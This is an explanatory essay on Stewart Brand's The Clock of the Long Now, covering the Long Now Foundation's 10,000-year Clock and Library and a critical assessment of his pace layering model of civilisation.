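# Stewart Brand's The Clock of the Long Now and the pace layering model

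## The book, the Clock and the case for long-term responsibility

*The Clock of the Long Now: Time and Responsibility* is a 1999 book of twenty-five short essays by the American writer Stewart Brand. Brand explains why a group of technologists and artists around San Francisco wanted to build a mechanical clock that would keep time for 10,000 years, and a library to go with it. The book also presents pace layering, Brand's model of civilisation as six layers, from fashion to nature, that change at different speeds.

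Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the counterculture's directory of books and tools, and co-founded The WELL, an early online community. In the 1960s he campaigned for a photograph of the whole Earth from space, and he hopes the Clock will change how people think about time as that photograph changed how they think about the environment. He later co-founded Revive & Restore, which applies biotechnology to endangered and extinct species, and in 2026 he published the first part of a book on maintenance.

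### The foundation, the Clock and the Library

The idea for the Clock came from Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. When Hillis was a child, people talked about the year 2000, and thirty years later they still were. In *The Foundation*, the Long Now Foundation's statement of purpose, Brand quotes Hillis's complaint that the future had been "shrinking by one year per year" all his life. Hillis proposed a huge clock that would tick once a year, bong once a century and cuckoo once a millennium. In June 1996 he and Brand set up the non-profit Long Now Foundation, with a board that included the musician Brian Eno and the futurist Peter Schwartz.

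Because the gears that ordinary clocks count with wear down over centuries, Hillis used a mechanical binary computer instead, precise to one day in 20,000 years. A pendulum sets the clock's pace dependably, even when clouds block the sun, but it drifts, so Hillis used the exact timing of the noon sun to correct it. When a beam of sunlight reaches the mechanism, its heat trips a trigger that resets the time. People with Bronze Age tools should be able to repair the whole clock. Rooney's *The Clock Of The Long Now* reports that the first prototype ticked in San Francisco moments before the end of 1999 and then went to the Science Museum in London.

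Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, funded the full-size Clock and provided a mountain in west Texas to house it. Fortune (2018) put the cost at $42 million and the height at 500 feet. GeekWire reported that year that Alexander Rose, then the foundation's executive director, expected "a year or so" more of installation and a year of commissioning before the first visitors. In February 2024 Hillis, in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*, expected full operation "in the next few years" and had no arrangements for visits and no final cost. The Clock is still under construction in 2026. The project began as practice for a clock on a mountain in Nevada, but the team found that even a practice clock needed such good materials and so much tunnelling that it might as well be the real one. Temperature changes between day and night power the timekeeping. Visitors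 must wind the dials, which otherwise show the date of the last visit.

The Library is much vaguer. Times Higher Education's *The library* (1999), an extract from the book, lists Brand's suggestions for its shelves: history, archaeology, epidemiology, science fiction arranged by date, the great textbooks, and a start-up manual for civilisation, proposed by the scientist James Lovelock, that would begin with how to make fire. Brand also wanted a Responsibility Record, in which each side in a public controversy would deposit its arguments and predictions. The Library would reopen them years later so that people living with the decision could see who had been right. The foundation has built some tools with similar aims, including Long Bets, which makes forecasters publicly accountable for long-range predictions.

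### A longer present and a faster future

Eno coined the phrase "long now". In the foundation's scheme, "now" extends a day either side of the present, "nowadays" about a decade, and the long now 10,000 years. Schwartz picked that number because farming, and then towns, began roughly 10,000 years ago, and Brand added an equal stretch of future for symmetry. Rose writes in *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions* that the intended effect is for people to see themselves in the middle of a 20,000-year story instead of at the end of a 10,000-year one. The foundation writes its years with five digits (02026) for the same reason.

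The book's central question is how to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". Warshall (1999) quotes it in *The Clock of the Long Now*, a review of the book for the magazine *Whole Earth*. Brand sees the speed of technology as one of the main obstacles. He usually illustrates it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, Brand (2000) argues that computers differ from earlier inventions such as cars and telephones, which changed quickly for a while and then settled down. Computer technology keeps accelerating because engineers use each generation of chips to design the next.

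Extended far enough, that trend leads to the Singularity, a predicted point at which self-reinforcing technological progress, usually through AI, moves beyond human understanding. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge borrowed the word from the physics of black holes, where prediction breaks down. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In the book's fourth chapter, also titled *The Singularity*, Brand adds other possible triggers, such as self-replicating nanomachines, and mentions that a popular date among enthusiasts is 2035, give or take a few years.

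Brand cares less about whether the Singularity will happen than about how expecting it affects people. Those who believe that everything past a certain date is unknowable have little reason to plan beyond it, and they begin to see haste as a virtue. In *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview with the same title as the book, Brand (1998) says people therefore feel "not really responsible" for a future they cannot see into. He expects humanity to "dodge" or "finesse" the Singularity, partly by building in correctives early, and he thinks the slower layers of civilisation could absorb even this shock.

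That is a large assumption, and the chapter contains almost no argument for it. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick objected that Brand accepts that drastic change is likely but avoids facing it. In *Re*, a mailing-list post, Broderick (2001) wrote that self-rewriting AI or indefinitely long lives would change everything about the project, including whether it makes sense. Brand has a partial reply, which is that if nobody can forecast the next fifty years, we should look after things that would be useful in almost any future rather than stop caring about the future.

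### The argument for slow institutions

Brand scatters his case across the essays. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some harms and benefits arrive only after decades or centuries.
2. Markets and elections look only a few years ahead.
3. So some institutions have to carry the longer responsibility.
4. A symbol such as the Clock can change what people think normal, and so make such institutions easier to build and keep.

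One of Brand's examples of a delayed effect is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans college tuition and cheap mortgages. L. W. Milam, reviewing the book in KRAB Archive's *The Clock of the Long Now*, quotes his figures that the programme cost $14.5 billion and returned eight times that in taxes over twenty years. Global warming and toxic waste have delayed harms, many of which will fall on people who are not yet born. They are also counterexamples to Brand's maxim, repeated in The Seattle Times' *Keeping Track Of Time*, that bad things happen fast and good things happen slowly. But the GI Bill is weak evidence for the value of foresight. By Brand's own account, its backers acted from gratitude and justice, without any profound view of the future, and twenty years is well within the reach of ordinary politics.

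People usually claim that markets and elections encourage short-term thinking with more confidence than the evidence supports. Brand's founding statement lists them among things the short attention span "might be coming from", but offers no measurement. Rose says the average Fortune 500 company was 61 years old in 1950 and is 18 now. The starting date can't be right, since *Fortune* first published the list in 1955, and a young company need not be short-sighted. The book also contains a counterexample. According to a passage that a reader quotes in *Continuity Stewart Brand Clock of the Long Now*, the Swedish parliament ordered twenty thousand oaks in 1829 for the warships of the 1990s, and in 1980 the forestry department wrote to the navy that its timber was ready. The parliament of 1829 was an assembly of estates, so this proves little about modern democracies, but it does show a legislature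 planning 150 years ahead.

The favourite example in Brand's circle of an institution carrying a responsibility for centuries is New College, Oxford. Brand retells the story, which comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, in *The Beams of New College*, a passage from his 1994 book *How Buildings Learn*. In the story, beetles had got into the great oak beams of the dining hall, and only the college forester knew where to find replacements of that size. The founders had planted a grove of oaks to replace the beams, and for five hundred years each forester had told the next to leave those trees alone. In an interview for Web of Stories, Hillis includes the tale in his account of how the Clock began, but adds that it "may be apocryphal". The British politician David Cameron told it to a Conservative Party conference.

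The college's archivist, Jennifer Thorp, called the story a "myth" in 2008. As the student newspaper Cherwell reported, she pointed out that when the hall was built, the college did not yet own the estates where the trees supposedly grew. Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford* dates the purchase to 1441, nearly sixty years after the hall went up, and says the college rebuilt the roof in pitch pine in 1786, apparently because it could not get large oak. British History Online's *New College* confirms the 1786 rebuilding and dates the next replacement to 1865. These dates count strongly against the story, though Rose (2008), in *The oak beams*, answered that Brand had "chased it all down and verified it", without giving the evidence.

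The foresters apparently grew oak, hazel and ash together, cut the hazel and ash every twenty years or so, and let the oaks grow large for any later construction. No founder seems to have planned five centuries ahead. Still, this arguably fits Brand's question better than the legend does, because long-term thinking had become a routine that people could follow without being wise.

Rose has looked at organisations that lasted for centuries. Of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old, 3,100 are Japanese, and about 90% of all companies that old have 300 employees or fewer. Among 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% are in the alcohol business, not counting pubs and hotels. Some forty universities have passed 500 years, which Rose attributes partly to their having to win over a new generation of students every year. At the Ise Shrine in Japan, carpenters build an exact replica every twenty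 years and then dismantle the old one, so each generation of masters trains the next.

The Long Now Foundation calls this research preliminary. Rose counts survivors but not the small Japanese breweries that failed, so we can't tell from the figures whether being small or selling alcohol helps a firm last. The research also has a problem as support for Brand's argument, because a brewery survives for three centuries by selling beer to people who are alive at the time, and its age isn't evidence that it took responsibility for anyone else's future.

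No organisation has come close to lasting 10,000 years. Rose, in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years*, calls the machine the easy project and the institution the difficult one. The foundation's record supports this, since it neither owns nor maintains the Texas Clock. Hillis says that caretaking takes different skills, and more money than the foundation has. The case for slow institutions therefore supports less than Brand's rhetoric implies. Somebody has to look after slow things, and a succession of ordinary organisations that renew themselves might be able to do it.

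### Whether a monument changes anything

Brand bases his faith in symbols on the photograph of the Earth. He said in 1998 that before it "there was not really an ecology movement". That is too strong, since Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962 and the US Congress passed the Wilderness Act in 1964. The photograph mattered because it gave a growing movement its emblem, but it did not start that movement.

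Warshall, otherwise an admirer, was unsure why thinking about 10,000 years, "rather than twenty or two thousand", should make anyone more responsible now. He asked whether Paul Allen of Microsoft had needed to think in millennia before paying to save a forest. Brand's answer is that the benefit is indirect. He suggested that people who get used to asking what they owe to the year 12,000 will probably also act on some nearer concerns, such as by putting more money into schools. Eno hoped the Clock would become the kind of myth that shapes behaviour without anyone having to mention it.

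There is at least one good example of the Clock's influence. In his 2020 blog post *The Long Now*, the engineer David Rosenthal recalls that a talk by Brand and Hillis about 25 years earlier first got him thinking about long-term digital preservation. The idea for LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system for preserving digital material, came a couple of years later. Hillis offers weaker evidence, which is that he often meets people who say the Clock has made them take 10,000 years seriously. Both effects came from hearing about the Clock, years before anyone could visit it, and Hillis accepts that the story has most of the effect. He thinks building the Clock inside a mountain gives the story more weight. He may be right, but nobody has yet compared the decisions of people who have come across the idea with those of people who haven't.

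Future Library, an artwork in Oslo, gives people more to do than the Texas Clock, which can keep time with no one there. *A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes how writers hand over manuscripts that will stay secret until 2114, and how people walk into the forest every year for the handover. The novelist Amitav Ghosh addressed his manuscript to his grandson, who would be 89 when it opens. Like the rebuilding at Ise, each ceremony gives a new group of people a stake in the next one.

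### The dead hand

A more serious worry is that, if Brand succeeds, long-lasting institutions could hold later generations to old mistakes. Brand recognises this problem. He calls one chapter "Dead Hand", and he describes ageing computer systems that no one understands or can fix, but that no one can do without. He also tells of China's first emperor, who burned books and planned a long-lived dynasty, which lasted fifteen years. Rose says more bluntly than the book that long-term thinking is "not inherently good" and that the foundation has to ask what it is trying to perpetuate.

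In the closing pages, Brand replies that wisdom avoids "detailed, brittle plans" and works to expand people's options. An intact ozone layer leaves the Earth with more options, and degrees gave veterans more. The Swedish oaks fit this principle well. The navy no longer needed them, but Sweden had a mature forest to use or enjoy as it liked.

This seems right for soil, schools and the atmosphere. It is less convincing for an institution with a charter, an endowment and members, because it must choose which options to keep open and will tend to defend its choices. The Clock does little harm in this respect, since it commits nobody to much. The Library would be more exposed to this problem, because in the visit Rose imagined for the US tax authorities, its main vault holds 1,000 books chosen by the founders.

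### Reception

Reviewers in 1999 and 2000 tended to admire the project but differed over the book. Publishers Weekly's *The Clock of the Long and Now* praised it as "mind-stretching". Warshall thought it important, though he was writing for a magazine that grew out of Brand's own *Catalog*. Milam called the Clock a gimmick, but he meant it kindly, as a way to get readers to think about what they leave behind. Cornwell wrote in a *Times Higher Education* feature that the scheme might be hard to take altogether seriously if it were not for the people behind it. The Seattle Times' reviewer noted that the essays do not add up to a complete position. The Irish Times' *The Clock of the Long Now*, a short notice of the British paperback, complained of a "tepid exploration" full of repetition but called the undertaking powerful.

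Deveson (1999), a teacher, wrote the most careful of the mixed reviews, *Time can wait*. He accepted the argument for reframing time but judged the Library to be "still firmly at the fantasy stage". He was surprised that its plans had so little room for poetry, since anyone who tells children about Odysseus joins a process three thousand years old. The six layers didn't persuade him either, and seemed to him more like a personal statement by veterans of the New York avant-garde than a worked-out theory. Broderick had doubts about the rest of the book but urged everyone on his mailing list to read at least the chapter on the layers.

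## How the six pace layers work

Pace layering began as a way of thinking about office buildings. The British architect Frank Duffy had seen that some American firms supplied an office's long-lasting "shell and services", while others fitted out each tenant's interior with "scenery and sets". In *The origins of facilities*, Duffy (2007) recalls explaining this to an "incredulous" British profession when he came home in 1971. He and his colleagues set out the scheme in *Planning Office Space* (1976), which Harris calls a masterpiece in the obituary *Frank Duffy*.

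Gyford (2004) records the lifespans of a building's layers in *How Buildings Learn by Stewart Brand*, a set of detailed notes on Brand's book. The shell lasts about 50 years in Britain and 35 in the United States. Services such as cables and lifts last about 15 years, and scenery, meaning partitions and dropped ceilings, lasts five to seven. People move the set, meaning the furniture, every few weeks or months. Workplace Insight (2023) gives the shell more than 70 years and scenery five to ten, so the figures are rough, but the order is the same.

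### Brand's six building layers

Brand expanded Duffy's four layers to six in the chapter *Shearing layers* of *How Buildings Learn* (1994). He also matched each layer to the people who deal with the building at that level.

| Layer | What it includes | How long it lasts | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Location and legal plot | Longer than generations of buildings | The community |
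| Structure | Foundations and load-bearing parts | 30 to 300 years | The community, through rules on size |
| Skin | Outside surfaces | About 20 years | The public |
| Services | Wiring, plumbing, heating, lifts | 7 to 15 years | The landlord |
| Space plan | Interior walls, ceilings, doors | 3 years in some offices, 30 in quiet homes | The tenant company or family |
| Stuff | Furniture, phones, lamps | A day to a month | The individual |

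Duffy told Brand that this way of thinking stops designers from "solving a five-minute problem with a fifty-year solution", or the reverse.

The slow layers mostly control the fast ones. How someone heats a room depends on the services, which depend on how well the skin holds heat, which depends on the structure. But the fast layers also influence the slow ones. In an example from the same chapter, reprinted in the *Urban Design Reader*, an office keeps replacing its electronics until the managers install a raised floor to make recabling easier. The air conditioning and electrical supply then have to change to handle the extra load.

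For this to work, the layers have to be able to slip past each other. If builders bury the pipes and wiring in the structure, nobody can replace them without breaking it, and owners may demolish a sound building because its wiring is out of date. As Gyford notes, embedding the layers in one another costs more over time, even though it looks efficient at first.

A slow layer can also help a fast one change. After the Great Fire of 1666, Londoners rebuilt in brick and widened the streets but kept the old property lines. The urban planner Kevin Lynch thought keeping those lines made the rebuilding quick, because people could start again on land they already knew.

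### What Brand took from ecology

In the 1994 chapter, Brand credits ecology with the idea that slow parts dominate. *A Hierarchical Concept of Ecosystems* (O'Neill, DeAngelis and colleagues, 1987) argued that differences in the speed of their processes organise ecosystems, and that ecologists can use those differences to divide an ecosystem into parts. In Brand's illustration, hummingbirds and flowers react to each other but hardly at all to the redwoods around them. The redwood forest reacts to changes in climate but not to the death of one tree.

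The ecologist C. S. Holling supplied a second idea, that fast processes influence slow ones most when the whole system is going through a major change. In *Cross-Scale Morphology, Geometry, and Dynamics of Ecosystems* (1992), he also tested whether a few processes set the main rhythms of an ecosystem and pull the other processes into step. Earlier work suggested that these rhythms often differ in speed by a factor of ten or more.

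In *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand combines these ideas in the example of a conifer forest. A needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years, and a patch of trees over many decades. A stand (a larger group of trees) takes a couple of centuries, the whole forest a thousand years, and the biome (the regional community of plants and animals) ten thousand. Each level is on average about six times slower than the one before. The crown limits what a needle can do, the patch and stand limit the crown, and so on up to the biome. New traits still move up in scale, because individual trees compete under crowding, pests and bad weather, and the more successful lineages spread.

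Each level of the forest is physically part of the next, as a needle is part of a tree. The layers of a civilisation aren't nested this way, since fashion isn't physically part of commerce. If slow layers constrain fast ones in a society, they must do it by other means, such as law, money and habit.

Brand also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote in *From Eros to Gaia* (1992) that humans have to survive on six timescales. The unit that must survive is the individual over years, the family over decades, the tribe or nation over centuries, the culture over millennia, the species over tens of millennia, and the whole web of life over eons. Dyson's explanation for people's conflicting loyalties is that humans evolved to meet the demands of all six timescales.

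Dyson's six levels are groups that a person belongs to, while most of Brand's six layers are kinds of activity. Only culture appears by name in both lists, and Dyson has nothing that corresponds to fashion, commerce or infrastructure. The lists are easy to confuse because both have six levels, and Dubberly Design Office's *Pace Layers Models* (2022), a collection of diagrams, even labels Brand's layers with Dyson's phrase "six distinct time scales".

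### From the 1996 sketch to the 2018 text

Brand drew the civilisation diagram in December 1996, after talking with Brian Eno at Eno's London studio. Saffo and Brand (2015) showed the sketch in a public talk, *Pace Layers Thinking*, and described two changes that followed from Eno's comments. The top layer changed from "Art" to "Fashion", and "Government" became "Governance". Brand said of the idea that "like all good things this was stolen", and named Duffy as his source. The novelist Bruce Sterling says in *Pace Layers* that Brand learned it from Gregory Bateson, the anthropologist behind the New College story, but Brand's acknowledgements do not mention Bateson.

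The diagram appeared in the 1999 book, and in 2018 Brand published a lightly edited version of the chapter in the *Journal of Design and Science*. In the copy that the Long Now Foundation hosts, the diagram's caption changed from "the order of civilization" to the order of "a healthy civilization". The change makes what sounded like a description of every society sound like advice about how a society should be. Brand both describes and advises throughout the text, often switching between the two without warning.

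### The six layers

Brand puts fashion at the top of the diagram and nature at the bottom, so an influence that moves "down" moves towards the slower layers. The civilisation diagram orders the layers by speed but, unlike his building diagram, doesn't give lifespans in years. Brand joked in the 2015 talk that it was "a data free document". The timescales in this section are therefore rough, and some are inferences from his examples.

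**Fashion**, which includes art, is the layer for trying things out, over a season or a year. Brand calls it "froth" and thinks it should be as irresponsible as society can bear. Most of what it produces disappears. Commerce sells some of it, such as each year's new car models, and occasionally an idea reaches a much deeper layer. Brand's example is multiculturalism, which began as entertainment and gradually became part of the structure of culture.

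**Commerce** turns novelty into goods and services over years. It should exploit and absorb the shocks from new technology and global markets, and pass some of the resulting wealth and speed down into new infrastructure. It needs law and custom from the layers below. Without them, Brand writes, it "easily becomes crime", as in some countries after Communism fell.

**Infrastructure** includes roads, sewers and communication systems, which take decades to pay for themselves. Ordinary investors won't wait that long, so governments guarantee bonds or grant monopolies, and the public puts up with years of disruption. Commerce can then use the result. Brand also puts education and science here, as "intellectual infrastructure", because their returns are large but delayed. The GI Bill's college tuition is a good example. He expects societies that can't wait for such returns, and cultures too rigid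 to let education advance, to fall behind.

**Governance** makes and enforces the rules that commerce works within, and it underwrites infrastructure. Brand gives no figure for its speed but thinks it should change gradually. He includes charities and other non-profit organisations in this layer, from local land trusts to the Red Cross, because they "serve the larger, slower good". They act within governance on concerns that belong to culture. Charities would have been hard to fit into the layer under the name it had until 1996, "Government".

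**Culture** changes over centuries and millennia, as language and religion do. Whole peoples create it, and it limits what laws and businesses can do. To show that culture changes more slowly than governance, Brand says that European names for the months have "varied radically since 1500" while the signs of the zodiac have kept theirs for millennia. The example is odd because the English months had the same names in 1500 as they do now.

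**Nature** supports the layers above it with water, soil, forests and a stable climate, and it sets the hardest limits. In Brand's account, a drought of three hundred years destroyed the Akkadian empire, which had lasted only a century, and earthquakes and a volcanic eruption brought down the Minoans. Nature belongs at the bottom because its basic conditions usually change slowly and no other layer can override it, even though some of its effects, such as eruptions, arrive in a day.

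### The rules of interaction

Brand sums up the rules in slogans such as "Fast learns, slow remembers" and "Fast proposes, slow disposes". The fast layers make many small trials, most of which fail without much harm. The slow layers keep the few that prove useful and limit what the fast ones can try next. When a shock comes, the fast layers respond first, so the slow ones can carry on as usual. Fake's *The Pace Layers of Civilization* quotes the 1999 wording, in which the fast parts "absorb shocks" and the slow parts "remember, integrate, and constrain".

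Brand describes the overall effect as negative feedback, in which a change in one part of the system sets off responses that dampen it. This is why he tells readers not to deplore the slowness of government and custom, and why he is confident about the Singularity.

Each layer mainly affects the ones next to it. Cars illustrate this, although Brand uses them only for the link between fashion and commerce. Stylish new models help manufacturers sell more cars. Those sales create demand for roads and some of the tax revenue to build them. Once the roads fill with cars, governments need driving licences, speed limits and insurance law. After a few generations, people see driving as a normal part of adulthood and choose where to live accordingly. In the bottom layer, nature, the exhaust builds up in the atmosphere.

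A constraint then travels back up through the layers. The atmosphere can take only so much carbon dioxide before the climate changes. People gradually come to see emissions as harmful, governments limit them, and utilities and councils install chargers. Manufacturers redesign their cars in response, and buyers start to find the old ones embarrassing. The real history was less orderly, and some people thought electric cars were fashionable well before chargers were common.

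Brand doesn't keep strictly to the rule about neighbours either. He says multiculturalism moved from entertainment to culture, skipping commerce and infrastructure, and that governance learns from fashion to follow opinion polls. The rule seems best read as a tendency. He is also vague about how large a change the fast layers may cause. He says they instruct the slow ones through accumulated innovation and "occasional revolution", yet revolutions are among his main examples of failure.

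### Two kinds of failure

In the first kind, a fast layer drives a slower one at the wrong speed. A fishing company has to earn enough each year to pay for its boats. If that means catching fish faster than they can breed, the stock shrinks and the next year's catch takes more effort. Brand expects commerce to destroy forests, fisheries and aquifers in this way if governance and culture allow it. Commerce is behaving normally in these cases, and the failure is in the governance and culture that should have restrained it.

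The second kind begins in a slow layer. Sometimes people change that layer too suddenly, and Brand blames the "catastrophic French and Russian revolutions" on abrupt changes in governance. A slow layer can also force its pace on others. Soviet governments made commerce and art follow five-year plans, a speed suited to building dams, and also tried to ignore the limits that culture and nature set. Brand concludes that the Soviet Union was "doomed" because it lost innovation from above and support from below.

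*How Buildings Learn* has a smaller version of the Soviet case. The state owned all the buildings in Eastern Europe between 1945 and 1990, so tenants had no stake in them and neither maintained nor altered them. In the chapter reprinted in the *Urban Design Reader*, Brand says this paralysed culture and the economy for decades, which is a large effect to attribute to buildings. He gives the revolutions and the five-year plans no more than a sentence or two each, so these examples illustrate what he means by failure but do little to show that he is right about the causes.

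### Historic preservation

Brand's most developed example of a society adjusting its own speeds is the movement to protect old buildings. In the Long Now Foundation's text, he says preservation became dominant quite suddenly in the mid-twentieth century, through bodies such as the National Trust in Britain and the National Trust for Historic Preservation in America. Even New York, once the American city most prone to demolition, began to preserve its downtown. Clothes could still change at the speed of fashion, tenants at the speed of commerce and transport at the speed of infrastructure, but buildings and neighbourhoods could not. Brand interprets this to mean that if some parts of society speed up, others have to slow down to keep the balance.

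The case shows how a concern in culture can come to limit commerce. People grew attached to old buildings, charities organised support for preserving them, and governments responded with rules and money. According to Gyford's notes on the preservation chapter of *How Buildings Learn*, developers in the United States get tax benefits for restoring a historic building if they meet federal standards. The standards favour repair and protect later additions as well as the original fabric. Developers can therefore still make money from the building, but mainly by finding new uses for it. The walls stay while the tenants and furniture change, which is the slippage Brand wanted in any good building.

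Brand's explanation for the shift toward preservation is less secure. The same notes quote the architecture critic Paul Goldberger, who thought that much of the belief in preservation came from fear of what would replace the old buildings. On that view, people were reacting to bad new architecture, not necessarily to the general speed of life. The shift wasn't that sudden either. William Morris had founded the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings in 1877, partly to oppose Victorian restorers who made buildings look older than they were. If the story starts there, the shift took most of a century, which fits Brand's idea that culture changes slowly better than his own account does.

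### Software, design and business

The first people to adopt the layers in large numbers worked in software, outside both architecture and social theory. Cool Tools' *How Buildings Learn* says that programmers think the book is addressed to them, because they often have to adapt "skyscrapers of code" that weren't built to be changed. This surprised Brand, who had not heard of "full stack design" (work that covers every level of a software product) until people told him that pace layers were a good metaphor for it. The notice for Brand and Saffo's talk quotes Phil Libin, then chief executive of the note-taking company Evernote, who called the chapter "the most profound thing I've ever read".

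The research firm Gartner turned the idea into a three-layer method for planning companies' software. Systems of record, such as the general ledger, change every six to twelve months, and companies plan them seven or more years ahead. Systems of differentiation, which support whatever a company does differently from its rivals, change every three to six months, and companies plan them one to three years ahead. Systems of innovation change weekly or daily, and companies plan them no more than six months ahead. Gartner advises companies to manage each layer differently. For example, a company can let a small team experiment with a new app under loose rules while keeping tight control over changes to its accounting system.

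Dubberly Design Office compares where companies placed their financial software in 2011 and in 2016. Most programs stayed in the same layer, but some had become standard products and moved to a slower layer. Brand's chapter describes ideas sinking through the layers in much the same way.

Designers have adapted the model more freely. Arango (2021), in *the culture layer*, introduces it with Brand's building diagram. His own version for product teams runs from the user interface, which changes fastest, down to the organisation's purpose. Circularity for Educators' *Shearing Layers of Change* (2023), teaching material from Delft University of Technology, applies the layers to architecture again, to help designers plan buildings whose parts can be replaced or reused separately. The Dubberly collection includes a version for a family trip to Disneyland, with separate rhythms for snacks, fuel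 and patience.

Its diagram of American law is more useful. Federal agencies issued 3,378 new regulations in 2015 and Congress passed 155 laws, while constitutional amendments come roughly once a decade and a new constitution once in hundreds of years. Brand puts all of these in the single layer of governance, so the claim that governance is slow is unclear unless it specifies which part.

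## Testing the model's claims

Sterling turns to pace layering whenever people ask him what is likely to happen. He also writes that nobody can falsify or quantify it, and calls it "basically a form of Californian mysticism". He uses it because the results are plausible and sound like common sense. In its account of the talk by Saffo and Brand, the Long Now Foundation suggests that the model may have lasted because the diagram is, as Brand remarked, "data free", and so contains no facts that can go out of date.

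Sterling's verdict is fair for the diagram as a whole, which can accommodate almost any event. It is too sweeping for the parts. Brand makes at least five separate claims, and evidence can bear on each of them:

1. Societies sort into layers that change at distinct speeds.
2. The order of the layers is fixed.
3. Slow layers constrain fast ones, and fast layers inform slow ones.
4. The mixture of speeds makes the whole society resilient.
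5. Each layer therefore ought to keep its own pace.

### Distinct speeds

The pace layering model implies that speeds of change cluster, with gaps between the clusters. This is a stronger claim than that hemlines change faster than religions, which hardly anyone would deny. Ecologists have methods of looking for such gaps in nature, though critics have found many of these methods subjective or opaque. *A method to detect discontinuities in census data* offers a simpler one, which compares real data with samples from a "neutral model" to see whether the gaps are more than chance would produce. Researchers could apply the same test to a society by collecting the lifespans of products, firms, roads, statutes and customs. If the lifespans formed a smooth spread, the six layers would be only a convenient way to divide a continuum.

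Brand has not tried to test the model's claims, and his descriptions are too loose to test as they stand. In the chapter that the Long Now Foundation hosts, he writes that culture keeps "century and millennium time". In *Elements of a Durable Civilization*, an essay that Long Now published in 2024, he writes that it takes "decades or centuries to budge". He also says in the essay that we should think of rivers, ecosystems and the climate as infrastructure, because people maintain infrastructure. But this moves much of nature, the model's slowest layer, into infrastructure, which is one of the faster ones.

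Economists have produced more careful versions of the same idea. Williamson's *The New Institutional Economics* (2000) sorted social institutions into four levels, a scheme he first set out in 1998, a year before Brand's book.

| Williamson's level | What it includes | How long major changes take | Closest of Brand's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social embeddedness | Customs, traditions, religion | Centuries or millennia | Culture |
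| Institutional environment | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries | Governance |
| Governance | How firms and their partners manage contracts | One to ten years | Commerce |
| Resource allocation | Prices and quantities | Continuous | Commerce |

Williamson's "governance" has little to do with government, so two of his levels fall inside Brand's commerce. He has no level for fashion, infrastructure or nature, and he says economists still need a way to bring in technology. In both schemes, customs change more slowly than laws, and laws more slowly than business. This gives Brand some support, although Williamson's ranges are also rough estimates, not measurements.

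Williamson guesses that culture changes slowly because nobody designed most customs, so nobody is in a position to redesign them. Customs last because they are useful, because believers value them as symbols, or because other institutions depend on them. Sterling insists that nothing could make fashion slower than commerce, but admits that he can't explain why.

### The order of the layers

Sterling's list puts infrastructure below governance, the reverse of Brand's order. His main example is Russia, which he describes as a network of gas pipelines with a state on top. The pipelines have outlasted both the Soviet Union and the businessmen who held power in the Yeltsin years. Both sold oil, as Putin's circle does now.

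"Governance" covers both ministers, who last a few years, and legal traditions, which last for centuries. A pipeline can outlast a minister, but Brand could reply that some legal systems are older than any pipeline. Whether governance is slower than infrastructure therefore depends on which parts of them are compared.

The economist Gérard Roland, in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004), raises a bigger difficulty. He classes political institutions as fast-moving because a central authority can change them in large steps, almost overnight. Social norms usually change slowly because no authority can decree new ones, although he notes that tolerance for cigarettes disappeared quickly. Legal systems fall in between, because a parliament can rewrite a law in a day but the law works only if people accept it.

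This is consistent with Williamson's claim that the basic rules of a society take decades or centuries to change, because Williamson is describing how often such rules usually change and Roland how fast they can. Williamson also lists exceptions, such as civil wars, military occupations, coups and financial crises, which occasionally allow broad reform. A constitution can go unchanged for a century and then be abolished in a week. Brand's diagram uses one axis for both the frequency and the speed of change, so it can't show a layer that changes rarely but quickly.

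Roland adds that the pace of politics depends on who holds power. In France, where the king had concentrated power in his own hands, political change was rare and sudden. The English king had to share power with the lords, and the political system there changed gradually. If Roland is right, the same layer can move at different speeds in different societies. The fixed order then becomes a loose ranking, with fashion and prices near the top, culture near the bottom, and a middle that varies from place to place.

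### Whether slow layers control fast ones

Brand writes that fast layers get the attention while "slow has all the power". Roland's best evidence for something like this comes from the institutions Europeans exported. Colonists brought their culture along with their laws to the settler colonies, which are now rich. British institutions worked less well in India, and Western-style states in Africa failed to produce growth. Roland concludes that political institutions work badly when they don't fit the slower norms underneath.

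The pattern is suggestive, but these places differed in many ways besides culture. Settlers built institutions for themselves, while colonial governments elsewhere ruled other people, often to extract wealth from them. Bad institutions could produce the same result without any mismatch between layers.

Roland also describes how slow institutions can cause sudden change, an influence mostly missing from Brand's model, in which slow layers mainly hold things steady. He compares these institutions to the pressure along a geological fault, which builds continuously until the ground suddenly moves. On this view, a gradual change in beliefs can cause an abrupt change in politics.

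The influence of fast layers on slow ones is harder to establish. Roland says that fast institutions can alter the course of slow ones, and *Theoretical Underpinnings*, a chapter on institutional change, describes a mechanism in which a reform that speeds up economic growth can end up changing norms and values too. Williamson draws arrows for this feedback in his diagram but says he mainly neglects it. A useful test would follow many societies through changes in law and belief and record which came first. If law changed first about as often as belief did, Brand would be wrong to give the slow layers all the power.

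### What ecologists have found

Brand took this part of the model from ecology, so the ecological evidence matters. In 2002 C. S. Holling and Lance Gunderson extended Holling's earlier work into a theory they called panarchy. Its basic unit is the adaptive cycle, in which a system grows quickly, matures and accumulates resources, collapses, and reorganises. Small, fast cycles sit inside large, slow ones.

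Two kinds of link connect the cycles. In "revolt", a disturbance spreads upwards, as when a fire in one patch of trees burns the whole forest. As *Resilient Biodiversity Conservation* explains, this is most likely when neighbouring areas are alike in species and stage of growth. In "remember", a damaged area recovers by drawing on the larger system around it, for example through seeds from intact forest nearby. These links resemble Brand's rules that fast layers propose changes and slow ones remember. Holling and Gunderson based the theory on ecological evidence, and its application to societies was a hypothesis.

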